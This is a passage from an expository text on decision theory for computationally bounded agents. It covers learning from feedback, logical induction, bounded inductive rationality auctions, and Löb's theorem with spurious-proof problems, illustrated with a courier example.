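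A learner can serve as an agent if it treats each bad report as a mistake. The rule that works with this server would have received a good report, so a bad report shows that the learner's reply differed from that rule's. A good report doesn't show that the replies matched, because a different reply might also have worked. The learner must therefore change its hypothesis only after mistakes. It receives at most m bad reports, and the extra failure arises because Juba and Vempala's safety condition lets one isolated failure go unreported.

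Their main positive result concerns rules that multiply each incoming number by a weight, add up the results and answer yes if the total reaches a threshold. The courier's junctions follow a rule of this kind, since the left road is correct if the posted figures add up to more than a certain amount. A courier that didn't know how much weight to give each figure, if any, could learn the rule from its mistakes. With ten figures and weights of about eight bits, there are more than 10³³ possible rules, too many to test one by one. But each mistake gives an inequality that the true weights must satisfy. If the courier always guesses weights near the middle of the region that satisfies every inequality so far, each mistake rules out a large part of that region. For n figures and b-bit weights, the number of mistakes grows roughly as n²(b + log n), however large the posted figures are.

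The method works poorly when there are many possible replies. Suppose the agent receives ten bits and has to reply with ten bits. Each reply bit must indicate whether a particular subset of the incoming bits, unknown to the agent, contains an odd number of ones. If the agent is told only whether its whole reply was right, Juba and Vempala's lower bound implies that it makes at least 512 mistakes in the worst case. If it is also told the position of one wrong bit after each mistake, it can learn to reply correctly after at most 100 mistakes. For each reply bit, the agent has to work out which of the ten incoming bits belong to the subset. Each mistake identified in that bit gives it a new equation in these ten unknowns, so it needs at most ten mistakes per reply bit.

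Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no agent with a realistic amount of time can learn most of the richer classes of even yes-or-no rules from good and bad reports. An engineer who wants agents to recover from misunderstandings would often do better to design more informative reports than to look for a better search method.

### Following a changing world with noisy signals

The switching rule relies on a good strategy staying good. In *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018) describe a very simple agent for a changing world with unreliable signals.

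The world is in either a good or a bad state, and in each round it switches with probability 0.001. The agent chooses between a safe action, which has a payoff of 0, and a risky one, which has a payoff of 1 in the good state and -1 in the bad state. It doesn't see its payoffs. It receives one of four signals if it takes the risky action and no signal if it takes the safe one.

| Signal | Probability in the good state | Probability in the bad state | What the agent does |
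|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | moves up one level |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | nothing |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | nothing |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | moves down one level |

The agent remembers only a number, its current level. At level 0 it takes the safe action, and in each round it moves up to level 1 with a small probability to see whether things have improved. At every other level it takes the risky action.

An agent that always knew the state of the world would earn 1 in half the rounds, an average of 0.5 per round. In Halpern and colleagues' simulations, an agent with five levels earned more than 0.4 on average, and one with two levels earned more than 0.15. An agent that always took the risky action, or chose at random, would average 0.

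The two-level agent loses by sometimes playing safe in the good state and sometimes taking the risky action in the bad state. Suppose it leaves level 0 with probability 0.2 per round. In the good state it drops back with probability 0.1, so it takes the risky action 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1) = 2/3 of the time. In the bad state it drops back with probability 0.4, so it takes the risky action 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4) = 1/3 of the time. If we ignore the rare changes in the world, it earns (2/3 − 1/3)/2, or about 0.17.

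A single misleading signal makes this agent give up, which happens after 10 rounds on average in the good state. By contrast, an agent at the top of five levels has to move down four more times than it moves up before it plays safe. That takes about 1,120 rounds on average in the good state and only about 12 in the bad state. Because the world stays in each state for an average of 1,000 rounds, ignoring most false alarms is well worth 12 rounds of losses.

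Halpern and colleagues also prove that, with suitable settings, the agent's average payoff approaches that of the fully informed agent as the number of levels grows, provided the world changes slowly enough. The agent calculates no probabilities and ignores two of the four signals. It is regularly wrong about the state of the world and has to risk a loss to learn more.

Slow changes of mind also have drawbacks. In an earlier model by Wilson, the world never changes and the agent makes a single decision at the end. Under these conditions, the best agent with a few levels rarely leaves its highest or lowest level. Two such agents that start one level apart can receive the same signals and reach opposite conclusions, because early evidence pushes one of them to an end level, where it gets stuck.

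### Signs on the courier's route

The courier, with only ten junctions, has much less room for error than an agent with an endless printing job. Suppose the courier can recover from taking a wrong road only by noticing a sign in time and turning back. A sensing function that eventually reports every failure is then useless, because the parcel is already lost by the time it reports.

The courier's shortcut picks the right road with probability 0.9. Suppose that a sign appears soon after 95% of wrong turns and never after a right one. When the courier sees it, it goes back and takes the other road. It gets past each junction with probability

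0.9 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.995,

and past all ten with probability 0.995¹⁰, or about 0.95, up from 0.35 without the sign. The courier's arithmetic is as bad as before.

Now suppose that the sign also misfires on 5% of right turns, and that the courier obeys it once at each junction. It then sometimes leaves the right road for the wrong one. Its chance at each junction is

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.95,

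which gives about 0.60 for the trip. The shortcut has stopped mattering. The sign is right 95% of the time on either road, so a courier that tossed a coin and then obeyed the sign would do just as well.

For a courier with a better shortcut, this sign would do harm. If the shortcut were right 97% of the time, the courier would arrive with probability 0.74 by ignoring the sign and 0.60 by obeying it. In general, if the shortcut is right with probability a, and the sign catches a fraction c of wrong turns and misfires on a fraction f of right ones, obeying it once helps only if

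(1 − a)c > af.

With the original shortcut and c = 0.95, the sign is worth obeying as long as it misfires on less than about 10.6% of right turns.

The courier can use the same unreliable sign more effectively. If it can look twice, with independent chances of error, and turns back only when it sees the sign both times, it catches about 90% of wrong turns and turns back by mistake on only 0.25% of right ones. Alternatively, it can turn back whenever it sees the sign, then check again on the other road and switch back if it sees the sign there too.

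| Sign | How the courier uses it | Success per junction | Success over the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.900 | 0.35 |
| Catches 95%, never misfires | obeys once | 0.995 | 0.95 |
| Catches 95%, misfires on 5% | obeys once | 0.950 | 0.60 |
| Catches 95%, misfires on 5% | obeys if it appears twice | 0.988 | 0.89 |
| Catches 95%, misfires on 5% | obeys every time | 0.992 | 0.93 |

The last two rows require each reading to be independent of the others. If someone has put the sign in the wrong place, looking again doesn't help. A courier that finds signs on both roads and obeys every one will walk back and forth forever. The sign also has to be independent of the shortcut, so adding up the same large figures again would not count as a sign.

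## Learning which shortcuts to trust when logic is too slow

To decide whether to obey a sign, the courier had to know how often its own shortcut was right and how often the sign was. Agents usually have to learn these frequencies from experience. This is hard for questions of arithmetic and logic, because an agent may have to act on thousands of answers before it has time to check one. The theory of logical induction describes how an agent can still learn what to believe about mathematical statements, and the theory of bounded inductive rationality describes how it can learn what to do.

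### Probabilities as prices

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats every mathematical statement as an asset worth $1 if true and nothing if false. The agent's probability for a statement is the price at which the agent will buy or sell a share in it. If the agent gives a 10% probability to a certain digit of π being a 7, it will buy or sell a share in that claim for 10 cents.

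Each day the agent writes down a new table of prices, while a theorem prover slowly outputs theorems. By day n, for example, the prover might have produced every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.

A trader is a program that uses each day's prices to choose what to buy and sell. It is efficiently computable if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's shares before anyone knows which statements are true by considering every assignment of "true" and "false" that the theorems published so far allow. The trader exploits the agent if the possible values of the trader's holdings, across all days and all assignments allowed on each day, have a lower bound but no upper bound, so that possible losses are limited and possible profits are not. The agent is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable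 trader exploits it.

Suppose an agent always prices 1 + 1 = 2 at 50 cents, and the proof appears on day 10. A trader buys one share every day. By day 9, it has spent $4.50 on shares that could still be worthless, which is the most it ever risks. From day 10 on, every share is worth $1, so its profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit. A trader can also profit without knowing what is true. If the agent prices a statement and its negation at 40 cents each, the trader can buy one share of each for a total of 80 cents, and one of them must pay $1.

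The Dutch book against an agent that was unsure of a digit of π required a bookmaker who knew the digit. A logical inductor only has to withstand bookmakers who can work out their bets efficiently, so it can be unsure of things that would take too long to calculate.

### How the agent sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any such theorem prover. Their construction starts with a single trader. The agent works out how the trader would respond to various prices and searches for prices at which the trader's orders on day n would earn it at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whatever is true. Over all days, the trader earns at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar.

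Such prices exist because a trader's orders, by definition, change continuously with the price. If a trader would buy a share at 40 cents and sell one at 60, it would do neither at some price in between.

To deal with all efficient traders at once, the agent combines them into one. For each trader k and each whole number b, it creates a version of the trader that can never lose more than b dollars, and gives it a weight of 2^−(k+b). The combined trader can lose at most the sum of b × 2^−(k+b) over all k and b, which is 2 dollars. If some trader k could exploit the agent while risking at most b dollars, the combined trader would get a fixed share of its unlimited profits and lose at most 2 dollars on everything else, so it would exploit the agent too. But the agent sets its prices so that the combined trader never earns more than a dollar, which means no efficient trader can exploit the agent.

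### What the agent learns before proofs arrive

If the price of a statement kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high, earning at least 20 cents per share each time. The price of every statement must therefore approach a fixed value. In the limit, every theorem has a price of $1, every statement that contradicts the axioms has a price of $0, and the prices obey the laws of probability.

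An agent could do that much by pricing every claim at 0 and switching to $1 whenever a proof appeared, but a logical inductor also has to recognise patterns before the proofs arrive. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. Running the program on input n proves the claim for that input, but may take millions of days. A trader can buy the claim for some input whenever its price is below 95 cents, wait for the proof, and then use the money to do the same again. It earns at least 5 cents each time and never risks more than a dollar. To avoid being exploited this way, the agent must price the nth claim close to $1 by day n, for all large enough n, however long the proof takes. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough earlier ones.

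Suppose an agent prices a list of claims that particular digits of π are 7s, with the digits so far out that it cannot compute the nth one by day n. A tenth of the claims are true, and there is no pattern to exploit, since no efficient method can pick out a group of them in which 7s are more or less common. The agent's price for the nth claim on day n must then approach 10 cents. If it kept dropping to 8 cents, a trader could buy at those times and make an average of 2 cents per share. Once the agent has time to compute a digit, the price of that claim moves to $0 or $1.

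The same reasoning applies to the courier's shortcut. If the shortcut is right for 90% of columns and no efficient test can tell which ones it gets wrong, a logical inductor will learn to give the shortcut's answers a probability of about 90%. If the shortcut fails more often on long columns, a trader could profit from probabilities that ignore length, so the inductor has to learn that pattern too.

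Logical inductors are also well calibrated, in a limited sense. Among the statements the agent gives a probability near 80%, the fraction that are true approaches 80%, if it converges at all. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example where it doesn't. Statements come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and for each group, a remote digit of π determines whether all its statements are true or all are false. After a true group, more than 90% of all the statements so far are true, and after a false one, fewer than 10% are. An agent that can't predict the digits should give every statement a probability of 50%, but it will look badly calibrated most of the time. This problem disappears if the agent can learn whether each prediction was right before making the next one.

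### Trusting its own future beliefs

An agent that plans to think more about a problem has to decide how much to trust the conclusions it will reach. A logical inductor can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, and it learns to make its current probability for a statement match the probability it expects to assign later.

This isn't enough for trust. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, an agent gives a statement a probability of 50% and expects to discover tomorrow whether it is true, but also expects to react by believing the opposite. On average it still expects tomorrow's probability to be 50%. They therefore prove a stronger property, which is roughly

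P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p.

If a logical inductor learns that it will later be more than 95% sure of a statement, it immediately becomes at least about 95% sure, even if it had considered the statement unlikely.

The exact version of this formula fails for some statements about the agent itself. One example is "on day n, the price of this statement will be below 80 cents." If the price that day is 70 cents, the statement is true and the agent should have priced it at $1. If the price is 90 cents, the statement is false and worth nothing. For a series of such statements, a logical inductor's prices approach 80 cents so closely that no efficient trader can predict whether they will be above or below it. But an agent that learned in advance that the price would be 80 cents or more could conclude that the statement was false, so it shouldn't defer to its later belief. Garrabrant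 and colleagues solve this by making the condition take effect gradually as the later probability rises past p. The agent then trusts its future beliefs in general but can still correct them about paradoxical statements like these.

A logical inductor learns a probability that it is reliable, which doesn't require the formal proof of reliability that Löb's theorem rules out. It also learns to expect that the axioms will not produce a contradiction within any stated amount of time, though it never becomes certain that they are consistent.

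### Why good predictions are not enough for good actions

Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10. It uses a logical inductor to estimate what it would get from each choice and takes whichever looks better. If it wrongly expects to get nothing from choosing the $10, it takes the $5 and gets $5, as it predicted. A trader could bet that the agent will get $10 if it chooses the $10, but the bet is void if the agent takes the $5, so the trader can't profit from the mistake. The agent can therefore go on taking $5 forever, even though its estimates come from a logical inductor.

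An agent can discover its mistake by occasionally trying each option at random. If it takes the wrong amount in 1% of rounds, it loses only 5 cents per round on average. But random experiments may do serious harm when some options are dangerous, and they may not help if other parts of the environment predict what the agent will do.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives an example of the second problem, based on a puzzle called Newcomb's problem. The agent chooses option A with probability p. Option A pays 1/4 + p/2, and option B pays p/4 more. An agent that always chooses A gets 0.75, and one that always chooses B gets 0.25. But the agent that always chooses A has a regret of 0.25, because B would have paid 1, while the one that always chooses B has no regret. Minimising regret therefore reduces the agent's reward by two-thirds.

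In another of their examples, a safe option gives a reward of 0.5. A risky option gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option in this same problem, and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent that always chose the better option would contradict itself. If it knew that it would choose the safe option, it would know that the risky one gave more, and would choose that instead. An agent without logical omniscience can learn that it gets 0.5 when it chooses the safe option and 0 when it chooses the risky one. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore base their theory only on the rewards the agent actually receives, not on what the other options would have given.

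### Hypotheses that make promises

In each round t, the agent sees a finite list of options, chooses one and gives an estimate e_t of its reward. It then receives a reward r_t between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a rule that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward h_t. It outpromises the agent when h_t > e_t.

The theory places two conditions on the agent:

- **No overestimation:** as the number of rounds grows, the average of e_t − r_t ends up at or below zero.
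- **Coverage:** if a hypothesis outpromises the agent infinitely often, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendation in some set of rounds M. The hypothesis's record, which is the sum of r_t − h_t over the rounds in M so far, must fall towards minus infinity over the rounds in which it outpromises the agent.

Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets both conditions for every hypothesis in a given class. Neither condition is enough alone, because an agent could avoid overestimating by always estimating 0, or avoid having to test anything by always estimating 1. Together, the conditions require the agent to estimate at least as much reward as any hypothesis that reliably yields what it predicts, and then to obtain that much.

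Suppose, for example, that the agent can either take a stated amount x_t or receive the value of a remote binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. One hypothesis recommends the stated amount and promises x_t. That promise always holds, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least x_t. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, the digit averages 0.5, so this hypothesis does better than it promises, as does one that promises 0.499 or any other amount below 0.5. In the limit, the agent's estimates must therefore be at least the larger of 0.5 and x_t. To earn that much on average, it has to choose the digit in nearly all rounds where x_t is below 0.5, and the stated amount in nearly all rounds where it is above. It never learns to predict a digit, and whenever it chooses one with an estimate of 0.5, that estimate is off by 0.5.

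Oesterheld and colleagues show that an agent can end up preferring a worse rule if it follows whichever one has had the highest average reward. In their example, one rule always picks the best option and another often picks a mediocre one. If the agent happens to test the good rule on days when no option gives a reward above 0.5, and the mediocre rule on better days, the mediocre rule will look superior. Promises correct for this, because a hypothesis can promise less on bad days and its record only counts the difference between promise and reward.

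### An auction among shortcuts

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is smaller. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its own estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so even one with a bad record can eventually afford another test. Each hypothesis's allowances must add up to infinity, but the average amount paid out in allowances per round must fall to zero.

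No hypothesis can bid more than it has, so balances never become negative. The winning bids can therefore exceed the rewards by at most the total allowances, which shrink to zero when averaged over the rounds, so the first condition holds. For coverage, suppose a hypothesis keeps promising more than the winning bid. It must lack the money to bid that much, or it would have won. Since it has received unlimited allowances, it must have lost an unlimited amount in tests where the rewards fell short of its promises.

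Researchers have used similar markets in machine learning for decades. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) traces them to John Holland's "bucket brigade", in which simple rules bid to post messages that could trigger actions. The paper describes the main results of logical induction and Oesterheld and colleagues' theory as precise versions of the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that nobody can reliably beat the market.

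As an example of the auction, suppose a courier has ten parcels to deliver each day and passes only five junctions on each trip. Its old shortcut of adding only the large figures is right 90% of the time at each junction, so it delivers about six of the ten parcels (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). It delivers two if it glances at the length of the column instead, and seven if it rounds every figure before adding. For simplicity, suppose these results are the same every day.

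Of the three hypotheses, one recommends glancing and promises 0.9, one recommends adding the large figures and promises 0.6, and one recommends rounding and promises 0.5. Each starts with a balance of 1 and receives an allowance of 0.1/t after day t.

| Day | Bid for glancing | Bid for large figures | Bid for rounding | Method used | Parcels delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.600 | 0.500 | glancing | 2 |
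| 2 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.500 | large figures | 6 |
| 3 | 0.450 | 0.600 | 0.500 | large figures | 6 |
| 11 | 0.593 | 0.600 | 0.500 | large figures | 6 |
| 12 | 0.602 | 0.600 | 0.500 | glancing | 2 |
| 13 | 0.208 | 0.600 | 0.500 | large figures | 6 |

On day 1, the hypothesis that recommends glancing pays 0.9 and gets back 0.2. With its allowance of 0.1, it has 0.4 left. It doesn't have enough for another test until day 12, and that test also goes badly. Its next tests come on day 629 and around day 34,300. The courier delivers four fewer parcels on each test day, but the tests become so rare that by day 629 the courier has delivered an average of just under six parcels a day.

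The courier never finds out the correct total of any column. It only needs to count the parcels that arrive.

The agent also never tries rounding, which would deliver seven parcels. The hypothesis that recommends rounding promises too little to win, and coverage doesn't require the agent to test a hypothesis that never outpromises it. A fourth hypothesis that recommended rounding and promised 0.7 would win almost every day. The guarantee therefore depends on the class containing hypotheses that recommend good options and promise roughly what those options deliver.

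### What the agent is guaranteed to earn

This problem largely disappears if the class contains every efficiently computable hypothesis. Suppose that in every round t, some option guarantees the agent a reward of at least L_t, and an efficient program can identify that option and calculate L_t. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the agent's average reward will be at least the average of L_t.

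The proof uses the hypothesis that recommends this option and promises L_t. This hypothesis never breaks a promise, so its record can't fall below zero, and the agent can let it promise more than the agent's own estimate only finitely many times. After that, the agent's estimates are always at least L_t. Because the agent doesn't overestimate in the long run, its rewards must be at least that high on average. A similar theorem covers options whose payoffs are random, or only look random to an agent with limited computing power.

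The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it covers. If the hypotheses can use time g(t) in round t, the auction needs g(t) multiplied by a factor that grows without limit but can grow as slowly as the designer likes. Without this extra time, some hypothesis in the class could compute the agent's choice in advance, recommend a different option and predict a reward of 1 for it. The agent could never test that hypothesis because it would never take the recommended option.

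### Two agents that learn about each other

Agents of this kind can also play games against each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. A player who defects therefore gets at least 0.2, whatever the other does.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem, a game theory result about the wide range of possible outcomes. For any pattern of play that gives each player more than it could secure alone, there are two boundedly rational inductive agents whose play comes as close to that pattern as we like. Conversely, if both agents' hypothesis classes include at least the very simple hypotheses, each agent's long-run average payoff is at least what it could have secured alone.

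The two agents could, for example, cooperate in 90% of rounds and each estimate a reward of 0.5. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises a reward of 1 exceeds both estimates, so they have to test it. They coordinate so that whenever one tests defection, the other defects too. The test then yields only 0.2, which is 0.8 less than the hypothesis promised, and its record keeps getting worse. Neither agent ever finds out what reward defecting would bring against a partner that cooperates. Oesterheld and colleagues note that agents that learn by minimising regret, by contrast, always end up defecting.

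This proof relies on a designer who builds both agents and coordinates their tests, so it doesn't imply that agents built separately will cooperate. The theorem also allows two agents to earn barely more than 0.2 each.

Logical induction may also help agents that can read each other's programs and cooperate only if they find a proof that the other will cooperate. Such an agent either finds a proof in the time available or doesn't. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, suggests that a logical inductor could instead estimate the probability that the other agent will cooperate and update it as the search continues.

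### Why the guarantees hold only in the long run

Both theories define a good agent by what happens over infinitely many rounds. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor after someone changes its prices on any finite number of days, for instance by setting every price to 0 on day 23. Knowing that an agent is a logical inductor therefore guarantees nothing about its beliefs on any particular day.

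A designer also can't calculate how long to wait for a provable statement's price to get close to $1. Suppose a program could take any statement and any margin, and output a day after which the statement's price would stay within that margin of $1 if the statement was provable. We could then find out whether any statement is provable by running two searches at once, one for a proof and one for a price outside some margin after the day given for that margin. If the statement has no proof, its price settles below $1, so the second search succeeds. One of the searches would always end and give us the answer, but no program can decide provability in arithmetic.

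The auction is easier to analyse. Larger allowances let hypotheses far down the list outbid the current winner sooner, but they also let the agent overestimate its reward by more. Suppose every account starts empty and hypothesis number i on the list receives 1/(t·i²) in round t, an example that Oesterheld and colleagues give. The total paid out then limits the agent's overestimation of its reward to about 0.012 per round over the first 1,000 rounds. But if the current winner always bids 0.5, hypothesis number 10 needs about 3 × 10²¹ rounds to save enough to outbid it. With a larger allowance of 1/(√t·i²), it needs only about 660 rounds, while the limit on overestimation over the first 1,000 rounds rises to about 0.10 per round. Hypothesis number 1,000 still has to wait more than 60 billion rounds, so the order of the list matters as much here as it did for the agent that tried one printer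 strategy after another.

Logical inductors also use their computing time poorly. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is far too slow for practical use and can't concentrate on the statements that matter for a decision. An agent that wanted to know about Goldbach's conjecture, for example, couldn't direct its effort there. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) adapts the idea for practical use by training language models against opponents with limited computing power that learn to bet against them. Andrews and Sarkar had earlier constructed Dutch books against language models, but only to measure how inconsistent the models were. Training against particular opponents can't be expected to protect a model from every efficient trader, so the theorems about logical inductors don't apply to these models.

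Oesterheld and colleagues' agent has to learn only from the reward it gets in each round. If glancing at columns delivered the most parcels today but wore out the courier's van, the auction would credit today's parcels to the hypothesis that recommended glancing, and charge the repairs to whichever hypothesis won on the day the van broke down. The agent must also be able to recover from a failed test. Losing four parcels on day 12 hardly affects a long-run average, but an experiment that destroyed the van would end the deliveries permanently.

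## What an agent can and cannot prove about its own success

A designer can prove, without knowing which of a courier's sums are wrong, that the courier will arrive. Proving this is harder for the courier itself, because it has to use the same reasoning whose reliability is in question. Two theorems of mathematical logic limit what an agent can prove in this position, even if it has never made a mistake.

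### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference whose proofs a computer can check. Let T be a formal system that covers basic arithmetic, as Peano arithmetic does. Since we can code any string of symbols as a number, T can express claims about its own proofs as claims about numbers. We write □P for the sentence of arithmetic that is true exactly when T has a proof of P, and ⊥ for a contradiction such as 0 = 1.

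The sentence ¬□⊥ means that T is consistent. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) is that if T is consistent, it has no proof of ¬□⊥.

Martin Löb's theorem (1955) is more general:

if T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

A system T is sound if everything it proves is true. In that case □P → P is true for every sentence P, but by Löb's theorem T can prove □P → P only when it can also prove P. *Math for AI safety* notes that Gödel's theorem is the special case where P is ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which means that T is consistent, so if T proves its own consistency, it also proves a contradiction.

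The proof of Löb's theorem uses three facts about T:

- If T proves A, then T also proves □A, because it can check the proof.
- T proves that □(A → B) and □A together imply □B.
- T proves □A → □□A.

It also uses a sentence that refers to itself. Gödel's methods let us construct a sentence S for which T proves

S ↔ (□S → P).

S means "if this sentence is provable, then P". Now suppose T proves □P → P, and reason inside T from the assumption □S. By the third fact, □□S follows. Since S and □S together imply P, the first two facts show that □S and □□S together imply □P. By supposition, □P implies P. So T has proved □S → P, which is equivalent to S, and has therefore proved S. By the first fact, T also proves □S, and from □S and □S → P it proves P.

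### Why an agent cannot approve a successor like itself

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this to agents that act only on proof. Suppose agent A takes an action only if system T proves that the action will achieve its goal G. A considers building a faster agent B, which would also use T and follow the same rule. B is worth building because it can find actions that A hasn't thought of, so A can't work out in advance what B will do.

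A does know that B will take an action b only after finding a proof that b achieves the goal. In symbols, if B does b, then □(b → G). To conclude that the goal will be achieved, A needs

□(b → G) → (b → G)

for every action b that B might take. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if it already proves b → G. A can therefore approve B only if A could already have approved everything B might do.

Suppose B could throw a parcel into the river. A knows that B would do this only if T proved that doing so would get the parcel delivered. Such a proof seems absurd, yet A can't rule it out, because A would have to prove that T doesn't prove a particular sentence. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so this would also prove that T is consistent, which A can't do by Gödel's theorem.

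An agent has the same problem with its own future. Suppose a courier that moves only when it can prove it will arrive is at the first of ten junctions. Its arrival depends on nine later choices, which it will base on proofs it hasn't found yet. Unless it can work out those choices now, it can't prove they will be right, so it never sets off.

One partial remedy is to give the successor a weaker system. Let T₁ be T with □P → P added as an axiom for every P. An agent that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T, but that successor can't approve another like itself. Adding ten such layers allows ten generations, each with a weaker system than the last. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) similarly concludes that a system that has to certify all its own proofs would generally need a substantially stronger theory.

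Alternatively, B could give A each proof before acting. A can then check the proof and accept its conclusion without trusting B in general, but A has to be present for every decision. Other remedies use probability instead of proof. Logical inductors, for instance, learn to trust their future beliefs without a formal proof that those beliefs will be reliable.

### A car that proves the faster road is slower

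Besides failing to prove things, an agent that reasons about its own program can find a valid proof that leads it to the wrong action.

A driverless car can take either of two roads to its destination. The fast road would get it there at 1 p.m. and the slow road at 2 p.m. The car has an accurate map and a copy of its own program. It lists every sentence of the form "if I take the fast road, I arrive at x, and if I take the slow road, I arrive at y", where x and y can each be 1, 2 or 3 p.m. It puts these nine sentences in random order and looks for a proof of each in turn, giving up on a sentence after trying all proofs of up to a million characters. As soon as it proves one, it takes the road with the earlier arrival time in that sentence.

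One time in nine, the first sentence on the list is

P: if I take the fast road, I arrive at 3 p.m., and if I take the slow road, I arrive at 2 p.m.

The car first supposes that P has a proof. It would then find that proof, take the slow road and arrive at 2 p.m., so the second half of P would be true. The first half would also be true, because the car would not take the fast road, and in formal logic "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false. The car has now proved □P → P. By Löb's theorem it can also prove P, so it finds that proof and takes the slow road.

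Each of these steps is valid, and P is true because the car doesn't take the fast road. The mistake is to use P to compare the roads. If a passenger asks when they would have arrived by the fast road, the correct answer is 1 p.m., but the logical "if" doesn't answer that question. The car also never sees evidence against its choice, because it arrives at 2 p.m. as it predicted.

An agent that relies on proofs can make the same error when choosing between $5 and $10, a case Demski and Garrabrant analyse as the "5 and 10" problem. Their agent takes the $10 unless it finds a proof that taking the $5 would bring more. If it searches long enough, it proves that taking the $10 would bring nothing, and takes the $5.

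An agent that looked at the shortest proofs first would avoid the error here, because the honest proof, that taking $10 brings $10, is short. But *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes how a long calculation can make the honest proof longer than the misleading one. If the car needs a long traffic calculation to find out when it would arrive by the fast road, the honest proof has to include that calculation. The misleading proof stays about the same length, because it doesn't depend on what happens on the fast road. Looking for short proofs first may then make the error more likely.

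The same post also shows that an agent can choose badly even if it checks every proof that someone else supplies. In the example, a badly chosen search procedure gives the agent a valid proof that action 1, which yields 5, is at least as good as any other action. Because the proof is valid, it passes the check, and the agent gets 5 when it could have had 10.

Benson-Tilsen (2014) attributes errors of this type to "too much self-knowledge", which suggests making the agent less certain of what it will do. An agent that is certain it won't take the fast road can't calculate an ordinary conditional probability of arriving at 1 p.m. given that it takes that road, because the formula gives 0/0. With some uncertainty the agent can do the calculation, but the answer may still not be sensible. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that nearly always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray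 damaged its circuits. It expects going right to end badly because it would be malfunctioning, so it keeps going left. Occasional random choices give better evidence, but only if the agent can't predict when they will happen. Otherwise it can treat them as a separate case and learn nothing about its normal choices.

A simpler design works for the car. The car can use the map to calculate when it would arrive by each road, without including its own program in the calculation, and take the road with the earlier arrival time. In this design, the designer has separated the car from its environment in advance. This separation is harder when the environment contains copies of the agent or other agents that predict it, because how the agent decides then affects the outcome of each option.

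### Objections about soundness and proof length

The car avoids two problems by looking for a proof of P itself, rather than a proof that P is consistent with its map. Accepting any sentence it could prove consistent would be unsound, because a sentence and its negation can each be consistent with the axioms. The car would also never accept anything under that rule, since by Gödel's theorem a consistent system can't prove that a sentence is consistent with its own axioms. The car also doesn't assume that every provable sentence is true. It derives □P → P for one particular sentence, from what its own program would do with a proof.

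A more serious objection is that Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length, and the car stops at a million characters. Andrew Critch proved a version for limited proofs in 2016, and Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, establish it for a specific proof system. Write □ₖP for "P has a proof of at most k characters", and let φ[k] be a sentence that may mention the limit k. If T proves that

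□ₖφ[k] → φ[k]

for every k above some number, then there is a threshold beyond which φ[k] really does have a proof of at most k characters. A car with a high enough limit will therefore make the same error. The theorem doesn't show whether a million characters is enough, and *Math for AI safety* lists the length of the required proofs as an open problem.

Duclaux and colleagues use the theorem to find a self-fulfilling error in a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma. The program defects if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates. This sentence is true whenever the program defects, whatever the opponent does. A proof that the program defects would therefore lead to a proof of the sentence, which would make the program defect. By the bounded theorem, such a proof exists for all large enough limits, so the program defects against every opponent, even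 one that always cooperates. Critch and two colleagues had earlier written that the program would cooperate with that opponent.

Self-fulfilling proofs can also help. Suppose a program cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of this program will cooperate with each other. A short enough proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate, so by the bounded theorem such a proof exists, and both find it. With the payoffs used earlier, each gets 0.6. A program that always defects would get only 0.2 against this one, which never cooperates with a defector.

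Limiting the length of proofs also changes what an agent can prove about its own reliability. For any particular sentence P and limit k, T can prove □ₖP → P by checking every text of up to k characters. If one of them is a proof of P, then T proves P. If none is, T proves that □ₖP is false. The implication follows in both cases. But with 50 symbols and a limit of a million characters, there are more than 50^1,000,000 texts to check, so the agent could never find the proof this way.

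### Relying on soundness without proving it

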